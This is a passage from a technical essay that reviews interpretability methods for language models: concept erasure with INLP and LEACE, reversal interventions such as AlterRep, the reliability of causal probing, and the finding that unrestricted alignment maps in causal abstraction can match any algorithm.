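Elazar and colleagues acknowledged this, and their results illustrate it. When they removed coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than usual. The altered vectors still contained enough information to identify the words, and a later layer can compute a tag from a word. A small effect at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that BERT doesn't use the property. The objection has less force at the last layer, because Elazar and colleagues treat everything after it as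 a single matrix of word vectors, and a linear map can't recover a property that no linear classifier can find.

One reply is to remove nonlinear information too. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can do this without destroying other information, because a network could in principle store a property in encrypted form. Recent methods have more modest aims. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested the removal of gender from short biographies. Afterwards, three kinds of nonlinear classifier identified gender correctly 54.3 to 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for always guessing the more common gender. They still identified the person's profession about three-quarters of the time. On another dataset, the classifiers still scored up to 7 points above guessing.

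Such results show that the classifiers tested could not recover the property, but they don't guarantee that no other classifier could. Stronger removal can also bring back the problem of damage. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), keeping fewer dimensions makes the property harder to recover, but each dimension removed may also have carried other information.

### Properties that go together

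A classifier trained to find one property may also use other properties that tend to occur with it, and INLP then removes those too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* shows that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

The proof concerns linear classifiers that maximise their margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Suppose one number in each vector perfectly separates texts with negation from texts without it, and the network uses another number for its main task. If the second number agrees with the negation label on the examples nearest the boundary, giving it a little weight moves those examples further away. This increases the margin without improving accuracy, so training produces a direction that combines both numbers. Projecting that direction away mixes the two features, and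 later projections can't separate them.

The paper tested this on classifiers that had no reason to use the property. One classified pairs of MultiNLI sentences by whether they contradicted each other. Its training examples all had the same label for negation words such as "nobody" and "never", so removing negation should have made no difference. But wherever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that all these classifiers used the property. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, because on artificial data it could leave a classifier more dependent on the property than before.

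A random control wouldn't reveal this error, because random directions seldom align with the features the task needs. The restoration control might reveal it, because restoring information about whether a sentence contains "never" doesn't replace lost information about contradiction. BERT passed the restoration control on coarse tags, but Elazar and colleagues had to retrain its output layer to use the restored labels, and the new layer could also have learned to compensate for the loss of other features.

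LEACE avoids the slanted boundary but not the underlying problem. Two groups' average vectors differ in everything correlated with the group, and LEACE removes that whole difference. It can also leave the property recoverable within part of the data. Suppose 80 per cent of the women in a set of biographies are nurses and the rest surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. After erasure, one number in the vectors might have these averages:

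| | Nurses | Surgeons | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Men | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

This number satisfies LEACE's condition because its average is the same for all women as for all men. But within each profession, women score 0.6 lower than men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes LEACE's overall condition from a separate one that must hold within each class of the main task, and neither condition guarantees the other.

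### A task that requires the property: grammatical number

Lasri and colleagues chose a task that a model can't solve without the property being tested, because researchers can't tell from word prediction in general how much any one property should matter. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb has to agree with "boy", not with the nearer noun "keys". They hid the verb and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". Two of Lasri's coauthors, Tiago Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell, had argued in 2020 that probing should estimate mutual information, but here they used probes mainly to find directions to delete.

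They ran INLP at each of BERT's layers, separately for nouns and hidden verbs, and removed grammatical number from either the subject noun or the hidden verb. The table shows how many directions they removed and how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell on the agreement task.

| Layer | Noun: directions | Noun: points lost | Hidden verb: directions | Hidden verb: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
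| 0 (input) | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions caused a drop of at most 1 point, except at layer 0, where the drop was 6 points for nouns and 3 for hidden verbs. BERT evidently relies on grammatical number at the noun in the lower layers and at the verb in the upper ones, and moves the information from the noun to the verb in between.

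Probes alone would not have revealed this. They could extract number from nouns almost perfectly at every layer, including the last four, where removing it made no difference. A linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together also recovered number from both, and from hidden verbs. But removing that probe's directions from the hidden verb had little effect on agreement. BERT stores number in different directions for nouns and verbs, and the shared probe used a combination that BERT doesn't rely on at the verb.

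These comparisons also answer some of the doubts about INLP. BERT did as well as before when Lasri and colleagues removed the number directions found for verbs from nouns, or those found for nouns from hidden verbs. These directions are a better control than random ones because they also came from a probe for number and carried information about it, but for another kind of word.

At layer 8, removing grammatical number from the noun lowers accuracy by 4 points, while removing it from the verb doesn't lower accuracy at all, although BERT still has to choose the right verb form. One likely reason is that other words also encode the noun's number. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the hidden verb from attending directly to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, even when they did so across several layers. When they stopped every word from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40.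 Most of the information reaches the verb through other words, so removing a property at one position can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses that property.

### Vectors that a model never produces

Every English noun is singular or plural, so a vector with number deleted corresponds to no sentence, and a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network normally works. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) introduced AlterRep, which changes a property's value instead of deleting it. AlterRep finds the same directions as INLP but pushes the vector to the other side of each classifier's boundary. In the earlier example, (2, 1) scored 2 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the direction four times rather than twice gives (−0.4, −2.2), which scores −2. With this method, the paper found that BERT uses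 the boundaries of relative clauses when it predicts a verb's number, in the way English grammar requires.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on subject-verb agreement in BERT. They trained separate probes to check each altered vector. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the subject's number. After a removal, the probe should assign equal probability to singular and plural, and after a reversal, it should assign all the probability to the opposite number. Preservation, which the paper calls selectivity, measures how little the intervention changed the number of another noun in the sentence. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and preservation, so a method scores well only if both are high. The table shows the best setting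 for each method at BERT's last layer.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear reversal | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear reversal | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

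AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the difference between them comes from reversing the property instead of deleting it. AlterRep also had the clearest effect on behaviour. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 per cent of the time before the intervention and almost never after it. Damage alone should not make a model do worse than guessing, so an almost complete reversal is stronger evidence that the model uses the property than a fall in accuracy is.

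The low scores for removal are harder to interpret. The checking probes were trained only on natural vectors, and Canby and colleagues suggest that vectors without number are too unfamiliar for the probes to classify reliably. If so, INLP's completeness of 0.33 may be due as much to the probes as to INLP. The same doubt applies to BERT's later layers, which were not trained on such vectors either.

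No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear reversals did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues take this as a hint that BERT stores number less linearly in its earlier layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M. It introduces a new method, which usually has higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD.

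Reversing a property can still produce unnatural vectors. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network with three hidden units to show this. Natural vectors of class A activate the first or second unit, and those of class B activate none. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' average vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network classifies it as A, but only because the third unit becomes active, which never happens with a natural vector of either class. The experiment seems to confirm the hypothesis, even though the network reached its answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

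Some unnatural changes are harmless, such as those in directions that the rest of the network ignores. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention pushed vectors away from their natural distribution, but they did not measure INLP or LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' figures suggest that INLP changes vectors much more than LEACE does. With visible words, the cosine similarity between the original and altered vectors was only 0.31 for dependency labels and 0.37 for fine tags under INLP, but between 0.89 and 0.95 for all three properties under LEACE. A smaller change is less likely to activate an unused route but can still do so. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts, because one that looks harmless in some sentences may change the output in others.

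## Causal tests also need a limit on complexity: Sutter et al., 2025

Deleting or reversing a property can show that it matters to a network's output, but not what the network computes with it. Causal abstraction tries to test this too. A researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be following, then checks whether changing one step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

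*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) showed that the argument about probe complexity also applies to causal tests, which had seemed to avoid it because they measure what the network does rather than what a classifier can learn. Tiago Pimentel, one of the co-authors, had also worked on the mutual-information and Pareto papers.

### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Suppose a network sees two pairs of symbols and has to answer "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results.

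The answer is "no" for both the base input A A B C, where only the first pair matches, and the source input A B C C, where only the second pair matches. If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace its result for the first pair with the source's result, both pairs count as different and the answer becomes "yes". This replacement is an interchange intervention. If the network follows the algorithm, copying the right part of its activations from the source run to the base run should also change its answer to "yes".

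Finding the right part of the network is hard. Suppose the network computes *p* for the first pair and *q* for the second, each equal to 1 if the two items match and −1 if they differ, but stores them in two neurons that hold *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. Its later layers answer "yes" if the first neuron's value is further from zero than the second's.

| Run | Neurons | (*p*, *q*) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
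| Base | (0, 2) | (1, −1) | no |
| Source | (0, −2) | (−1, 1) | no |
| Base with the source's first neuron | (0, 2) | (1, −1) | no |
| Base with the source's second neuron | (0, −2) | (−1, 1) | no |
| Base with the source's *p* | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) | yes |

Swapping the value of either neuron fails. The swap works only if the researcher converts the neurons' values into *p* and *q*, swaps *p*, and converts back. This conversion function is called an alignment map. It must be invertible, and here it is linear, since *p* is half the sum of the two neurons' values and *q* is half the difference.

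Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if some alignment map makes them agree on every swap. In practice, researchers learn the map by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed, a method called distributed alignment search. They usually allow only rotations or similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

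### If the map can be any function

Sutter and colleagues proved that, without a restriction on the map, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, without a tie.
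4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. In a layer with two coordinates, one of which stands for a variable in the algorithm, the map turns each input's activations into a pair of numbers that no other input shares. Input 17 might get (17.1, 17.2), and input 42 might get (42.1, 42.2). Either number is enough to identify the input, and therefore to determine the value that any variable in any algorithm would have for it.

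Swapping the first coordinate from input 42 into input 17 gives (42.1, 17.2). No input produces this pair, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations the pair converts back to. If the algorithm's answer after the swap is "yes", they choose activations from which the network answers "yes". They do the same for every other mixed pair.

There is always an unused activation to choose. There are only countably many mixed pairs, but if one vector leads to "yes" without a tie, so do the uncountably many vectors close to it. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

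The fifth assumption covers the case with no swaps. Converting activations with the map and then straight back returns the original activations, so the map can't correct the network's ordinary mistakes.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

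### Random networks that pass the test

To see what happens with maps that can be learned, Sutter et al. compared one that leaves the neurons unchanged, one that is linear, and a RevNet, which is a neural network whose computation can be run backwards.

Sutter et al. started with the task of comparing two pairs, with vectors instead of symbols, and a small network with three hidden layers of 16 units. Whether the network still seemed to use the separate results in its third layer depended on the map. With linear maps, the match to the two-step algorithm was much worse in that layer than in the earlier ones, but with a ten-layer RevNet it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

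The RevNets could not match one proposed algorithm, which copied the first vector and did all the comparisons later. Its IIA stayed around 50 per cent. When trained on 1,000 swaps, a RevNet could fit more than 99 per cent of them, but when trained on 1.28 million, it fitted no more than 55 per cent of them. The map that the theorem guarantees was evidently too complicated for a RevNet of that size.

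Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithms they knew in advance. The rule "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" always gives the same result as "*q* and (*p* or *r*)", but the intermediate steps differ. They trained one network to store the first version's steps in its second layer and another to store the second version's. With a linear map, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly at that layer, but matched the other algorithm in only about 75 per cent of swaps in one case and 65 per cent in the other. With a RevNet, both networks matched both algorithms almost perfectly, so the test no longer showed which one a network had learned.

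This is strong evidence that a flexible map can hide a real difference, but not evidence that ordinary networks store their variables linearly. The training was designed to place each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map was bound to find it.

The most striking results came from Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Replacing the variable's value with its value from a sentence where the giver was named first should change the answer to "Ben".

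Only the two larger models learned the task. But with RevNets, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100 per cent when their weights were still random. After full training, the two smaller models scored below 100 per cent.

A random model can reach perfect IIA and still fail at the task because IIA counts only runs with a swap. In those runs, the map can replace the network's activations with ones that produce the desired answer. Without a swap, the model still does the task badly. These models also violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiment covers cases that the proof does not.

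The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The table shows how well each kind of map matched the algorithm at the model's middle layer.

| Map | Match during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including at random weights |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
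| Linear | Close to perfect only once training had finished |

In one of five other training runs, the same model never learned the task, and in another, even the RevNet failed to find a match. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this RevNet was poorly trained.

### How far the parallel with probes goes

An unrestricted probe can recover anything that the sentence determines, because the activations preserve the sentence. An unrestricted alignment map can match the network to any algorithm for much the same reason. Both results assume that different inputs have different activations. In both cases, researchers must choose between a linear restriction, which may miss what the network stores non-linearly, and a flexible method, which may itself perform the computation they attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and say that the debate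 about probes never resolved it.

The remedies are similar too. Sutter et al. note that the CausalGym benchmark had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. The table above also resembles a plot of accuracy against complexity, because as the model trained longer, a simpler map was enough. That trend reveals something about the model that an eight-layer RevNet's perfect score does not.

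But causal tests differ from probes in two ways. An unrestricted probe that succeeds on new text still shows that the activations contain information about the label. A perfect match with an unrestricted map doesn't show that the model implements the proposed algorithm, since a rival algorithm with different steps would match equally well. The map also has more freedom than a probe, because it both reads the source's activations and determines the activations that the later layers receive.

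Under a tight limit on complexity, the causal test is usually harder to pass than the probing test. A linear probe can succeed on a by-product that the network doesn't use, like the letter *c* in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, but swapping that by-product alone doesn't change the output. This may be why linear maps followed the Pythia model's progress on the task quite closely, while probes had tagged words from untrained LSTMs nearly as well as from trained ones. However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests to Sutter and colleagues that the maps may also learn part of the task.

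### New names and new tasks

If the problem is overfitting, one option is to keep the flexible map and make the test harder. The Pythia maps had been tested on new sentences that reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the RevNet failed to match the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model. It still matched the algorithm perfectly to the trained model, and the linear map did reasonably well there.

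This is the most useful result in the paper for anyone who wants to keep using causal abstraction. It resembles the probing studies that kept test words out of the training data. But the evidence is limited to one task, one model size and one layer. It also doesn't show whether new names would expose a false match in a trained model that can't do the task, or whether they would distinguish between two algorithms that both fit.

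Geiger and colleagues' reply centres on generalisation. They compare the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements any computation. Many philosophers thought they could avoid this conclusion by requiring the system's causes and effects to mirror the computation's. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping between the system and the computation is unrestricted.

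Sutter et al. nevertheless keep the permissive definition. They argue that if the aim is to control one fixed network on a known set of inputs, a perfect alignment map gives complete control, however complicated the map is. But the map may lack explanatory value, because people usually want to explain a network's behaviour on new inputs as well.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces stand in the same relation. If the child checks each pair separately and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows as well. An alignment map made from a lookup table of shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They also cite an experiment in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar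 currency.

This reply makes the theorem less damaging, but it has the same drawback as the definition Pimentel and colleagues used in 2020, under which BERT's vectors encode everything the sentence does. If every capable network implements every algorithm, "implements" is as uninformative as "encodes" was under that definition, and researchers need another way to judge which mappings explain more. Geiger and colleagues accept that this will require stricter limits on mappings, and they expect the right limits to vary between kinds of system and task.

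Testing on new inputs cannot fully replace such limits either. In an online discussion, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, one participant points out that an algorithm may match a network on any finite set of inputs and fail on the next one. One can always construct a second network that behaves identically on the tested inputs and differently on others, so some assumption about the untested inputs is unavoidable.

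### Whether networks store variables linearly

A linear restriction would be easy to justify if networks stored their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues list studies in which linear methods found causal variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and other tasks. In 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly. But most of the listed studies looked only for linear variables, so they were unlikely to find non-linear ones.

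Some smaller networks are counterexamples. When recurrent networks were trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, they used a vector's direction to store each symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A linear map can't separate two positions that use the same direction.

Other supposed counterexamples are less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. No single direction captures a circle, but a circle can lie in a plane, which a linear map can pick out. These findings are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that every variable is one-dimensional than against linear maps. They also cite non-linear probes that found more grammatical structure than linear ones, but this shows what a probe could extract rather than what the model used.

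Causal abstraction can't easily settle the matter, because choosing a kind of map already involves assuming an answer. During ordinary training on "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)", the linear map's match with the version that computes both "ands" rose in the last two layers and then fell, while the RevNet's match stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have switched from a linear code to a non-linear one. But RevNets often scored above 80 per cent on random networks in the same task, so a persistently high score is weak evidence for a non-linear code.

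Researchers have tried restrictions between the two extremes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to locate causal variables in language models, describes one entry that added an MLP to the usual linear method. It also describes a simplified version that was less flexible but still non-linear. The report warns that highly expressive maps could be used to find almost anything. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead studies the condition that each concept should have its own block of learned coordinates, and that changing the block should amount to changing the concept. This condition can't be enough without further limits, because the lookup-table map also gives every variable its own coordinate.

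*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all four from the 2025 paper, describes how linear maps can also go wrong by joining two unrelated directions. One distinguishes the inputs by some property but has no effect on the output, while the other steers the output.

They imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that registers the subject's gender but has no effect on the model's output. Its value is −3 for "the man next to the counter" and 3 for "the woman next to the counter". Another neuron makes the model write "are" when it is positive and "is" when it is negative, and its value is −1 for both phrases. The two neurons' activations are (−3, −1) for the man and (3, −1) for the woman.

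A researcher now swaps the component along the diagonal between the two neurons. Putting the woman's component into the man's activations adds 3 to each number and gives (0, 2), so the model writes "are". The swap seems to show that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number, although the gender neuron has no influence on anything. A linear probe would also have found gender in these activations, but it would not have seemed to show that the model uses it.

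In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour shows that the account is false, because without a swap the model writes "is" after both phrases. A false account of something the model does would be harder to detect. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

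Other researchers raised a related objection to causal abstraction when they showed that a swap can work through directions that the network's later layers normally ignore. Defenders replied that using such directions isn't a fault in itself. The disagreement then depends on whether the two directions operate independently in the model. *Parasite Features* offers conditions that should usually be enough to show independence, but concedes that independence is difficult to define for a deep network.
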